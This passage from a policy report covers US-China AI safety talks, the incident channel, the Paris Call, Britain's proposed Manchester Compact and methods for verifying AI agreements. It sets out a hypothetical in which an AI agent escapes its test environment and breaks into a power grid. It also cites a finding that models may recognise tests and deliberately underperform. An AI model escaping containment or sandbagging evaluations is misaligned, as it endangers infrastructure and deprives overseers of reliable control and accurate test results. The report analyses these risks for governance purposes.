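Meanwhile, the United States accused Chinese companies of copying American models through distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. A company can acquire some of a rival model's abilities this way without stealing its weights.

The White House had accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" technology theft before the Beijing summit. On 8 September three American agencies, including the National Security Agency, formally accused six Chinese firms, among them DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" of distillation. The agencies said the firms had probably acted with "Chinese government awareness". China called the accusation "groundless", according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*.

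The dispute makes it harder to discuss safety. An American lab may fear that explaining in detail how it tests and protects a model would help a competitor copy that model. But a copy may lack the original's safeguards, so the American government has a safety reason to raise the subject as well as a commercial one. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told The Straits Times that the two governments could discuss distillation at later meetings, once they trusted each other more.

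### New York and Washington, September 2026

Despite the accusations, Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng negotiated for 12 hours on 20 September at JPMorgan Chase's headquarters in Manhattan, according to Qazinform's *US, China agree to establish AI security framework ahead of Washington summit*. Bessent said afterwards that they had "formalized" the AI dialogue and would reconvene in Shenzhen in two months. The United States had also proposed a way for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. Bessent said the next step was to define protocols for the worst threats, such as uncontrollable agents, or non-state actors with cyber or biological weapons.

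China's commerce ministry called the session the two countries' "first dialogue on AI" under their trade consultations, as Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported. The description is accurate because the earlier Geneva meeting was separate from those consultations. AI had now become part of the trade talks, and the two men responsible for AI safety were also negotiating over tariffs and farm goods.

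This arrangement has an advantage over the Geneva talks, because Bessent and He can speak for their leaders and meet regularly. But a trade dispute can now delay talks about safety. Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University, had suggested in May that the governments discuss chip exports in separate meetings, and MacCarthy and Schonander also wanted export controls kept out of the safety talks.

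Xi then made a three-day state visit to Washington. When it ended, both governments announced the dialogue, the incident channel and a further exchange in November. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Neither said when the incident channel would start working. Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

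### Bessent's speech and the Shenzhen meeting

On 10 November Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations, a New York non-profit, that the dialogue should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, but warned his audience to "harbor no illusions" about the differences between the countries (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)).

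A China Daily editorial (2026) responded two days later. It supported dialogue to manage risks and prevent misuse, but accused the United States of contradicting itself by promoting cooperation on AI while restricting high-tech exports to China. On 16 November the US Commerce Department tightened those restrictions again.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November for about an hour and discussed AI along with trade, Taiwan and Iran. Xi said the two countries should work together against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times (2026), which relied on Xinhua.

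Bessent was more specific on CNBC the next day, saying the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", using Trump's term for AI. Trump told reporters the same day that he and Xi had agreed on some "joint guardrails" (Frudd 2026, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI 'Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous'*), but he did not say what any of them were. He had also told Fox News that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", though he had just told the APEC leaders that he opposed globalist regulation.

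Vladimir Putin joined Trump and Xi for a three-way meeting. Their joint statement covered nuclear risk reduction, UN reform, energy supplies and international courts, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026).

### Did the November session take place?

It is unclear whether officials held the separate session on AI that the two governments had promised for November. United Daily News (2026), a Taiwanese newspaper, reported on 21 November that the session was confirmed for the 27th. On 24 November, Gilad Abiri (2026) called for discussion of what the dialogue should cover next in an essay for the Chinese magazine Caixin, and the magazine's caption still described the session as due that month. As of 5 December, neither government appears to have announced that the session took place or published any result.

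Other working groups' meetings were publicized. Global Times' *1st meeting of agricultural working group under China-US Board of Trade* reported that American and Chinese officials discussed farm trade in Beijing on 23 and 24 November, and that China's commerce ministry announced the meeting the following day. Even the two militaries' meetings that month, on crisis communications in Washington and on unsafe encounters in Shanghai, became public. The lack of public reports about the AI session is therefore some evidence that it was delayed, though the governments may have met privately.

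They may also have counted the Shenzhen summit as the session. Bessent had said in September that the teams would reconvene there, and he said in his November speech that he expected the leaders' meeting to advance the dialogue. But the summit does not fit the date in United Daily News, and nothing published indicates that the exchange on testing methods he had promised took place.

### Two accounts of each meeting

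Each government describes the talks in its own words, and the differences affect what the other can later hold it to.

| Meeting and subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May: what the leaders agreed | A "protocol", especially to keep models from non-state actors (Bessent) | An "intergovernmental dialogue on artificial intelligence" |
| New York, September: status of the talks | The "USA-China AI Dialogues", now "formalized" | The "first dialogue on AI" under the trade consultations |
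| New York, September: incidents | The United States proposed a notification system | Not in the commerce ministry's summary |
| Washington, September: name of the dialogue | US–China Super Intelligence Dialogue | China–US AI Dialogue |
| Washington, September: terminology | The leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" | China "respects the US side's wording" |
| Washington, September: incident channel | A channel to help de-escalate serious incidents | A "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |
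| Shenzhen, November: safety | "Joint guardrails" and "moderate regulations" (Trump) | Closer communication and coordination against safety risks |
| Shenzhen, November: military decisions | Humans always involved; no autonomy for major military actions (Bessent) | AI always under human control; no mention of military decisions |

The US and Chinese governments agree most closely on the incident channel. Both announced it in similar terms in September, so neither can easily deny having promised it.

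The argument over "super intelligence" has little practical importance, but it shows how the two governments handle a disagreement. Trump wrote that Xi "seemed to like" the new name for AI, and the White House announced that the leaders had agreed to use it. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that China's foreign ministry answered that it attached importance to the American position and respected the wording. The ministry was politely declining to agree, and Chinese officials went on saying "AI".

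The same thing may have happened with the statement on military decisions. In the Chinese account, Xi's only relevant remark was that AI should remain under human control, a point he had already made in Washington in September. Perhaps he agreed to more in private and his government chose not to publish it, or Bessent may have applied a general remark about human control to the armed forces. No joint text is available to settle the question, and an understanding that only one side has described is weaker than the Lima statement.

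Bessent's own descriptions also differ, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He first spoke of "any military decisions", but later in the interview said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The first version might require a person to approve every strike, while under the second a general could approve an operation and then leave machines to choose the targets. A Czech report from Centrum.cz, *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, raised the question of what human involvement requires and found that the American government had not answered it.

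The narrower version fits American plans better, since in September Pete Hegseth, the US secretary of war, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the military's use of AI and drones. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it.

### An intrusion, step by step

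The incident channel is the most practical result of the talks, but whether it would help depends on the details.

Suppose an American company is testing an unreleased AI agent overnight. The agent breaks out of its test environment, takes over servers in Singapore and uses them to enter a power company's control network in southern China. Nobody told it to do this. At four in the morning, Chinese engineers notice that something is collecting passwords and moving towards the computers that run the substations.

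Chinese officials can see a skilled intruder and an address in Singapore, but they cannot tell whether the intruder is a runaway agent, a criminal gang using an American model, or the American military. If they assume it is the military, they may break into an American power network in response.

The example is plausible. The Straits Times reported that a swarm of 700 OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026. Hugging Face and OpenAI could resolve that between themselves, but a Chinese power company in the same position would go to its government.

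First, the governments need a threshold for reporting incidents. Counting only those that cause damage would let the Americans wait until after a blackout to call, while counting every attempted break-in would produce so many messages that the people on duty would soon stop reading them. A workable rule might cover any AI agent that enters another country's critical infrastructure without permission, even if it does no harm. Stephen Wu, an investor, asked in The Straits Times whether a stolen model or a market crash would count. If a stolen model does, the United States could use the channel to complain about distillation, and China might stop answering.

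The company involved will probably know of a danger before its government does, but it may hesitate to report it, which would leave the government with no warning to pass on. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, told The Straits Times that the main concern was whether the governments would use the channel effectively. The newspaper also identified the absence of private companies as a gap in the plan.

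Bessent has said that either side should be able to warn the other promptly about serious incidents involving its models. That would cover a runaway agent, but not every likely case. If a gang in a third country attacks an American hospital with a downloaded Chinese model, the Chinese government may know nothing about it. Both sides therefore need to be able to use the channel for questions as well as warnings, and the Americans must be able to ask about an attack without accusing China.

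A telephone line between the two governments also needs someone to answer it. In 1999, American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after American planes accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. Each government needs a named office that is staffed around the clock, has a technical specialist within reach, and has permission to reply before the leaders have met.

A message saying only that the attack was an accident would prove little, because a government that had attacked deliberately could say the same. The Americans would help much more by sending the time of the escape, the addresses of the servers and the passwords the agent had taken. The Chinese could compare these with their own records and lock the agent out. The Americans would not need to share the model's weights or explain how it works, but they would have to admit that a company had lost control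 of it.

After the warning, the company has to stop the agent and confirm that no copies are still running. The Chinese government would probably want a written account within days and a promise that the Americans will delete any data the agent took. In return, the Americans would want China to hold off on retaliating while both sides establish the facts. If the agent is still active after the agreed time, the Chinese government has good reason to doubt the explanation.

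Sun Chenghao told The Straits Times in September that such a system would need much the same things: points of contact, a way to classify incidents and emergency procedures. He thought it could work without deep trust, because both countries know they are vulnerable. That seems right for accidents, where the sender also wants to avoid a misunderstanding, but it is less convincing if the sender would have to reveal an embarrassing secret.

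Very little of this is public. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) and the Greek technology site InfoCom (2026), which reported on the White House fact sheet, both found large gaps in the public record.

| What the channel must define | What is public |
|---|---|
| Threshold | "AI incidents", which American officials describe as "serious"; no definition |
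| Who sends | Either government, about its own models; no named office and no stated duty on companies |
| Who answers | Nothing |
| What they share | Nothing |
| What follows | The aim of de-escalation; no procedure or time limits |

The governments may have good reasons to keep names and telephone numbers secret, but they have less reason to hide the threshold, since companies need to know what to report.

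### Experts without authority

Asia Society calls the main bureaucratic obstacle an "expertise-authority gap". In both countries, the officials who best understand frontier models have little authority over them, while those with authority lack the specialists to evaluate them.

The best American evaluators work at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, formerly the US AI Safety Institute. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google and xAI voluntarily let it test their models, but it cannot block a release. It is also politically weak. In April 2026 the White House pushed out the centre's new head, Collin Burns, four days into the job because he had worked at Anthropic. In June officials reportedly told the centre to pause publishing its evaluations.

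The NSA has more influence and strong technical staff. But it attacks foreign networks as well as defending American ones, so a Chinese official might hesitate to tell it about a weakness in a power grid. Bessent's Treasury leads the talks because they grew out of trade negotiations, but it has few staff for them and has not traditionally worked on AI. In the example above, the American who could call He Lifeng might not understand what the agent was doing, and the experts who understood it could not order the company to shut it down.

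China has a similar problem. Its internet regulator, industry ministry, foreign ministry, security services and army all have some claim to responsibility for AI safety, but none is clearly in charge of evaluating frontier models. CnAISDA, China's network of safety institutions, cannot inspect companies.

Rivalry within the American government adds to the confusion. Shortly before the Shenzhen summit, Bessent said publicly that he was frustrated with the Commerce Department's delays in restricting certain chips. Guo Shan of Hutong Research said in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* that the Chinese "don't really know who they can talk to". She thought a scandal over Nvidia chips allegedly diverted to China had probably made talks on AI safety less likely.

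Secrecy also limits the exchange. Under the American executive order of June 2026, the government will use a classified test to decide which models have dangerous cyber skills. The test is classified because its thresholds could reveal how America attacks and defends networks, so Bessent can hardly share it with China as a best practice. Asia Society suggests that misuse of AI for nuclear and biological weapons might be an easier place to start, since neither government wants such weapons to spread. American nuclear laboratories have tested Anthropic's models for that danger since April 2024. The incident channel, however, will deal largely with intrusions into computer networks, where the two governments trust each other least.

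### A technical exchange or limits on development?

MacCarthy and Schonander want the dialogue to remain a modest technical exchange. Specialists from both governments would meet regularly to compare how they test models and reduce risks, starting with cyberattacks, weapons, and errors that could damage critical infrastructure. The two sides would not trade concessions. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment calls this "parallel" action, in which each government adopts safeguards because it thinks they are useful. This requires no verification because neither government makes promises that depend on the other side.

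Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, argues that the talks should go further and aim for safety agreements that would probably place some limits on China's AI development, along with "modest constraints on U.S. AI capabilities". He also favours tighter export controls, but would keep them out of the dialogue. Paul Triolo, an industry analyst, takes a middle position. He thinks the governments could create a crisis-management mechanism and define red lines for dangers such as AI-enabled cyber operations, model theft and autonomous military escalation. Abiri thinks the talks should next address what developers must do before they release a system, which could lead to limits if the governments made those duties binding.

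Whether the two governments need a technical exchange or an agreement they can verify depends on what is stopping each from acting. If officials do not know how to test whether a model can help someone make a pathogen, a technical exchange could teach them. It would do little about a race in which each government refuses to slow down because it expects the other to continue. In that case, each side needs a promise from the other and a way to check that the other is keeping it.

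In July MacCarthy and Schonander thought even Triolo's crisis mechanism was more than anyone could reasonably hope for in the next phase, but Trump and Xi agreed to such a mechanism, the incident channel, two months later. The leaders announced no red lines, however, and there has been no sign of an agreement to limit development. After Shenzhen, Bessent said the United States "must stay ahead" and called Chinese models dangerous. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News (*Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?*, 2026) that both governments want to avoid a catastrophe, but that the value they place on AI in their competition makes aggressive joint action very difficult. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told The Straits Times that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

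## The Paris Call and the proposed Manchester Compact

The US–China dialogue excludes other governments. In 2026, several middle powers tried to bring frontier safety back to larger meetings, whose texts had gradually dropped warnings about severe risk. In November, six states and ten AI companies backed a French-led declaration, the Paris Call. Britain wants the G20 to agree on a "Manchester Compact" a year later.

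### From Alberta to Évian

*The G7 Summit Missed an Opportunity for Progress on Global AI Governance* (Shamir and Khullar, 2025) found that G7 leaders meeting in Alberta in June 2025 mostly ignored the governance of leading AI models. Their main statement on AI was about prosperity, and their new schemes aimed to get governments and small firms to adopt AI faster.

France held the G7 presidency in 2026. Shortly before the leaders' summit in Évian, Emmanuel Macron and Mark Carney agreed to "ensure robust coordination on AI safety", according to the office of the Prime Minister of Canada. On 17 June the leaders had a working lunch with AI executives, including Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei. SecurityWeek reported that its theme was "ensuring a safe, rapid and effective deployment of artificial intelligence".

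Five days earlier, the US government had imposed its export controls on Anthropic's two newest models. Anthropic said the security concern did not justify them, and the dispute added to European distrust of American dominance in AI. It probably gave European governments a second reason to want international rules on safety.

Smaller efforts followed in the autumn. Norway and Finland collected support for their call to control frontier models. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada and the United Kingdom Renew Their Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Security* (2026) records that on 13 October Canada and Britain extended their joint work on AI security. Macron held a meeting at the Élysée on 9 November, which continued the contacts begun at Évian, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026).

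### Five promises

The 2025 Paris statement left out loss of control. By the Paris Call, twenty-one months later, France had mostly returned to the position on severe risk it took at Bletchley. The signatories made loss of control one of the main subjects of their joint work on evaluation, along with cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

Governments, companies and research groups all signed the same text, which often uses "we", so it is difficult to tell who has committed to what. The table draws on the official wording in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) and on ABC Color's account.

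| Subject | Who promises | What they promise | What weakens it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent evaluation | Governments, researchers and developers | A common framework for evaluating frontier models; developers will help qualified outside experts to test them | The framework builds on "existing frameworks"; outside testing happens "where appropriate" |
| Public repository | All signatories | Evaluation findings in a standard format, in a shared public collection | Only "non-sensitive" findings; a list of what it "could encompass" |
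| Incident alerts | All signatories | Better early warning of serious incidents, including cyberattacks and loss of control | Only "serious" incidents; signatories will study whether to create a dedicated mechanism |
| Interrupting models | Developers | A means of interrupting a model | No common level of risk at which to use it |
| Liability | Governments | Clearer rules on who is responsible for large-scale harm, including across borders | A promise to clarify, with no agreed rule |

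The firmest wording commits the signatories to "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards", with credible and independent outside evaluation, but only to standards "established or recognized by competent national authorities". How much a company promises therefore depends on how demanding its government's standards are, and a company whose government has set none promises very little. For OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, the most obvious national authority is the US government, which did not sign. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the promise on testing includes the phrase "where appropriate", and the developer may well be the one who decides when a test is appropriate.

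The repository is the most useful new idea. It would partly address the UN panel's complaint that developers choose which test data governments see. If companies published results in one format, officials could compare two models without relying on either company's summary. The collection might include testing protocols, benchmarks and the results of stress tests. However, the most important findings are also the most sensitive. Nobody should publish a detailed account of how a model helped a tester design a pathogen, and whoever holds such a result will presumably decide how much of it to make public.

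The Paris Call fills one gap in the US–China channel for incidents, because companies are parties to the Call. But it does not connect them to the US or Chinese government, and they have no common office to call while the signatories are still studying a dedicated mechanism. The governments also plan to open confidential channels for whistleblowers to report systemic risks. These could matter a great deal for models that companies use only internally, since an employee may be the only person willing to tell an outsider about them. It is less clear how Canada or France would protect an employee in California from an American employer.

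The promise on interruption requires less of companies than the promise to stop that they made in Seoul, because a company can install an off switch and never use it. An off switch also doesn't work on a model that people have already downloaded. Mistral AI and Black Forest Labs release models openly, and Hugging Face's main business is distributing open models, so these three of the ten companies would need another way to keep the promise for many of the models they handle.

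On liability, the governments want to protect victims "in case of large-scale damages" while giving AI companies legal "certainty", according to Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* These aims can conflict. A low cap on damages, for example, would give a company certainty but leave a bankrupt hospital with most of the bill. Three of the six signatory states now promising to address liability belong to the EU, which withdrew its proposed directive on AI liability in 2025, as Shamir and Khullar noted.

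The two official English versions also differ by one word. In the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), the signatories see an urgent need for results in "transparency, incident reporting, risk management and verification". The Canadian version leaves out "verification". The omission is unfortunate, though it may only reflect a late edit that one office missed.

### Who attended and who signed

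About 50 people took part, many of them by video.

| | Took part | Signed |
|---|---|---|
| Governments | Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone, UK, US | Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Netherlands, Norway |
| Companies | Seven, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI | Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI, Synthesia |
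| Others | The UN, the OECD, researchers and civil society groups | LawZero, SaferAI, AI Safety Connect, Ifri |

Macron wrote afterwards that he had secured "commitments from everyone" on evaluation, incident alerts and accountability, according to NDTV's *Emmanuel Macron Warns Of AI Risks, Seeks Stronger Safety Measures* (2026). This was an overstatement, because four of the ten governments did not sign. Global News counted Japan among the supporters, but Japan is not on the official list, which remains open to new names. Google and Meta did not sign either, although Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, had attended the Évian lunch.

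The American refusal is the easiest to explain. According to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026), Donald Trump had posted in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". More surprisingly, the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, joined the meeting. He was also in charge of the AI talks with China, so he had good reason to hear what other governments and the American labs were telling each other.

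Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, came closest to giving a reason. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that after the meeting she supported more exchanges on assessing risk and cited the expertise of Japan's AI institute, but stressed that states could take different approaches to monitoring models. This sounds like a polite reservation about a common framework. Takaichi may also prefer forums that Japan leads. In April she and Macron had agreed to promote international governance along the lines of the Hiroshima process, which Japan began, and Macron had welcomed her hope of hosting an AI summit, according to Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026).

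Britain's decision not to sign is the oddest, because the new text covers the national security risks that Britain had found missing from the 2025 statement. In its account of the meeting, Britain emphasised AI's promise for treating cancer and dementia, its AI Security Institute and its coming G20 presidency. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, may have wanted to avoid tying his G20 text to a French one, or to avoid beginning the presidency with a declaration the United States had declined. Diena.lt's *Andy Burnhamas* reported that in September he had also announced a partnership with the United States to use AI to protect critical infrastructure. These motives are guesses, and Sierra Leone's reasons are unknown.

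Sakana AI, based in Tokyo, and Synthesia, based in London, have made promises that the Japanese and British governments have not.

### The complaint about teeth

CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the Paris Call "lacks teeth", and Stanciuc noted that it sets no shared risk limits. Libnanews found no timetable or sanctions in the Élysée's communiqué. Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a centre for law and technology at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he objected to nothing in the text, but that without regulators to follow up, it would fail as earlier voluntary standards had.

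The record of the Seoul commitments suggests that the Paris Call's lack of deadlines matters. The Seoul commitments had a deadline, so METR could count the companies that missed it. One of them, Mistral AI, has also signed the Paris Call. If the repository is still empty in two years, nobody will be able to point to a deadline that the signatories missed.

Neither Macron nor the companies seem to have answered CeSIA directly. The French presidency defended the declaration in general terms, saying, according to ABC Color, that it brings together commitments from AI companies for a coordinated international response for the first time. That claim is hard to reconcile with the declaration itself, which cites the companies' Seoul commitments as groundwork, and with AI executives' earlier backing for the testing agreement at Bletchley. A better defence would be that outsiders can look for the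 public evaluation results and alerts, as they could for the observatories promised in Paris in 2025.

### The Manchester Compact

Burnham said in September that Britain would put AI at the centre of its G20 year and seek one set of global principles and standards. On 30 November he gave a committee of MPs a much more urgent version. Nations must "draw a line in the sand", he said, around the principle that humans always keep control of AI systems. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists four "guardrails" for the Manchester Compact:

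- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in
- developers are open with governments and the public about risks, and report incidents quickly
- independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks
- the public can be confident that AI is a force for good, built for science and medicine and kept away from bad actors

The first three overlap heavily with the Paris Call, though Burnham's list does not include liability. The fourth gives governments that care more about AI's benefits a reason to join.

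Human control will be the easiest to agree on, at least in general terms, because Xi Jinping and Trump have both spoken in favour of it. Independent checking will be much harder, because China is absent from the summit texts on outside testing and the White House accord is limited on audits. A British negotiator who wants every signature will be tempted to make the third guardrail vaguer, as the Indian hosts did with most of their text in New Delhi.

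Burnham's urgency came from a letter he had asked the AI Security Institute to publish. The institute wrote that AI which improves itself without human involvement "has come a lot closer in recent months", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. It believed that AI's capabilities could outrun people's ability to oversee them, though it stressed that this was highly uncertain. It also found "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

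Burnham also cited a cyberattack that had forced Britain's work and pensions ministry to take services offline the previous week. He said the attackers had used AI tools. Investigators had not identified the attackers. He added that Britain's cybersecurity centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined.

The timetable looks slow beside all this. According to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards*, the AI Security Institute is to publish details of new international standards before the G20 leaders meet in Miami in December 2026, and the Manchester summit is on 27 and 28 November 2027. Between the two summits, the G20's sherpas will have to turn four broad guardrails into a text. They can try out wording at the UN's dialogue in New York in May and the AI summit in Geneva in June, but the leaders' approval would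 still come a year after the warning.

Burnham told the MPs that the world could not wait until November 2027 to act and that international work should begin immediately. In the meantime, he offered the institute's expertise to other countries and asked companies to be transparent and let the institute help evaluate their models. Companies can refuse, so the technical standards may matter more than the compact. If the standards set out how much access outside testers need, how long a test should take and what a report must contain, a willing government could use them in early 2027 without waiting for Manchester. They may duplicate the work of the Paris signatories, who have also promised common technical standards.

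The G20 is also an awkward place to seek such an agreement. In Miami its leaders are due to adopt the Carolina Principles, which favour existing rules over new ones, and Britain will be asking the same governments for new commitments almost immediately afterwards. G20 members have gone ahead without Washington before. According to the Atlantic Council's *The G20 is moving forward on global AI governance*, the United States did not attend the Johannesburg summit in November 2025 and declined to join a declaration that dealt with AI, but other members adopted it anyway. However, that text was mostly about development and fair access, subjects on which other countries can do a good deal without the United States.

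Britain could look to India for support. In Johannesburg, Narendra Modi called for a "global compact on AI" with effective human oversight, "safety by design" and transparency, as The Telegraph India's *Modi urges global AI compact at G20 to curb misuse* reported. But three months later his government hosted the New Delhi summit and produced a declaration that did not contain the word "safety".

### Can a coalition of the willing work?

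France and Britain have chosen different strategies. Macron signed up the states and companies that were ready and accepted a short list of signatories. Burnham wants the whole G20, including the United States and China, and will probably have to accept weaker wording to get them all to sign. Both countries are middle powers trying to write rules for an industry based mostly in other countries.

The six states have leverage over developers outside their borders. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed the French text in Paris although the US government did not, so it already covers some of the most important American developers. These companies want to sell to European and Canadian customers and need some trust from the governments there. France, Finland and the Netherlands are also part of the EU market, which few large developers would want to leave. Governments can also write the same conditions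 into their own laws, and one good evaluation would be cheaper for a company than six different ones.

Expertise is the other advantage. The Associated Press reports that the American counterpart of Britain's AI Security Institute gets about $10 million a year, roughly one-eighth of the British institute's budget. If Britain writes the most practical tests and shares them, other institutes may adopt them because they work, which doesn't require Trump's signature. The testing plan and the company commitments of 2023 and 2024 also began as middle-power initiatives, though the Biden administration supported both.

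The first objection is that Google, Meta, xAI and every Chinese developer have not signed. A developer that tells the public about its model's dangers may lose customers to one that does not. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* doubted how effective the commitments could be without broader support, especially from the two leading countries. A company's commitment is also less reliable when its own government can overrule it. Anthropic could promise Canada early warning of a dangerous flaw, but the US government could then classify the information.

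The June export controls showed that both sides can use market access as leverage. A middle power can threaten to keep a model out, but its hospitals and banks may need the model more than the developer needs their business. Since JD Vance's speech in Paris, Washington has made clear that it regards foreign rules on American technology companies as a hostile act. A small group of states would have to expect trade pressure and stay united under it.

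Some of these governments also have mixed motives. Carney announced a $1.6 billion public investment in Cohere shortly before Canada and Cohere signed the same declaration. The investment gives Canada a financial reason to supervise Cohere leniently, though it may still be strict.

Middle powers could build frontier models themselves. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, a note by Yoshua Bengio with CeSIA and research institutes in several countries, calls for them to pool computing infrastructure, data and talent. The Paris Peace Forum (2025), which publicised the note, presents pooling as a way to preserve sovereignty and security. A shared laboratory would give its members some bargaining power and a model they could inspect fully. The obstacle is scale, because all countries outside the United States and China combined have less computing power in the largest AI supercomputers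 than China alone.

Middle powers can therefore probably shape how outsiders test a model, what a company must report when something goes wrong, and who pays for the damage in their own courts. They have no comparable way to stop an American or Chinese company from training a model, and the AI Security Institute's letter was largely about training. If Trump still opposes international guardrails in November 2027, Burnham will have to choose between a compact on human control without the United States, which builds most of the models, and one mild enough for Trump to sign.

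## How compliance with a frontier AI agreement could be checked

Andy Burnham wants independent experts to be able to check that AI developers are managing their risks, and António Guterres has asked for "independent and credible oversight". Both leave open how an inspector would find out what a company in another country is doing with its chips. On 24 November 2026 the Safe AI Forum, a non-profit that brings Chinese and Western scientists together, published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, a paper on this problem by twelve scholars from the United States, China and Europe. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) describe three complementary approaches, which they call oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based. They think the United States and China will need more research and testing before settling on practical arrangements. Earlier technical studies provide much of the detail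 about how these approaches would work, and the mechanisms they describe fit fairly well under the three headings.

### From a goal to a checkable claim

Nobody can check a promise to "test dangerous models before release", because nobody has defined what would count as breaking it. Shih and colleagues want governments to turn such goals into concrete claims. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research institute RAND, shows how this could work for rules about models, data and code.

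The governments first define which models the agreement covers, such as any model trained on thousands of AI chips over several months. They then agree on the tests, the passing score and when to test, perhaps each time training has used a set amount of compute. This turns a vague promise into a claim that an inspector with the right access can confirm or refute, such as "the model now running in this data centre is the one that scored below the limit on the agreed weapons test in March". *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by Amodo, a developer of verification tools, gives the similar example of a claim that training is following agreed code and data.

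To rely on such claims, Baker and colleagues argue, a government has to confirm four things:

- the developer produced the model and its outputs in the way it declared
- the model really got the declared test results
- the known data centres did no other large-scale AI work
- nobody has a hidden data centre, or enough scattered chips, to break the rule

A government that wants to cheat will exploit whichever compliance check is easiest to fake. Even excellent tests on a declared model do little to verify compliance if it can train a second model in secret.

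Even if the checks were perfect, governments could comply fully with an agreement and still release a dangerous model. Inspectors might establish that a model scored below the limit, but whether that score makes the model safe is a separate question, which Baker and colleagues leave to others. The UN's scientific panel found that models may recognise a test and deliberately do badly on it.

### Oversight: people with access

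The simplest way to learn what a company is doing is to station an observer there. According to The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*, Dario Amodei of Anthropic has proposed placing an independent evaluator inside each lab, with continuing access to the training process and extra checks once a model shows a specified dangerous ability. The evaluator would follow training runs as they happen, read the test logs, question the engineers and report to people outside the company.

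Reviewing a company's internal data and interviewing its staff can reveal things that satellites and power meters cannot. After doing both at Anthropic, METR, the research organisation that tracks companies' safety frameworks, concluded in November 2026 that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). But Anthropic redacted much of the report. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could help others to go faster. A foreign government that reads the report has to trust METR. Anthropic had also invited METR in, whereas a treaty inspector would need a right of entry.

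Baker and colleagues also include whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence as ways to check compliance. These methods need little new technology, but their reliability depends on how many people know about a violation, how loyal they are and how well they lie. An engineer on a secret government project may face prison for talking. Intelligence agencies can gather evidence without the other side's permission, but may be unable to share it without exposing a source.

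Oversight could start soonest, but Harack, Trager and colleagues think it is too unreliable to support an agreement alone, as they write in the Oxford-led report *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025). In China, there would also be little existing oversight to build on, since outside evaluators have no continuing role in labs there. The Korea Times' *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* (2026) cites a count by the consultancy Concordia AI in which only five of ten leading Chinese developers had published safety results with any release in the past year.

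### Proof: checking a record without reading the data

Proof-based methods are meant to let an operator show what its chips did while keeping the model and the data secret. The main tool is a cryptographic commitment, a short string of characters calculated from a piece of data. The string does not reveal the data, but if the operator later changes even one digit of the data, it will no longer match the string.

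*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes one design, which resembles a scheme from Harack and colleagues. It would work roughly like this:

1. Devices on the network cables, called taps, record the data that passes between chips.
2. The devices calculate a commitment for each piece of the record. The inspectors keep the commitments and the operator keeps the data.
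3. The operator declares what the chips were doing, such as answering customers' questions with a particular model.
4. The inspectors choose pieces of the record at random, and the operator brings the matching data to a sealed room. The computers there have no outside connection, and both sides have examined them.
5. Those computers confirm that the data matches the commitments, then repeat the declared work and compare the results.
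6. Only the verdict leaves the room.

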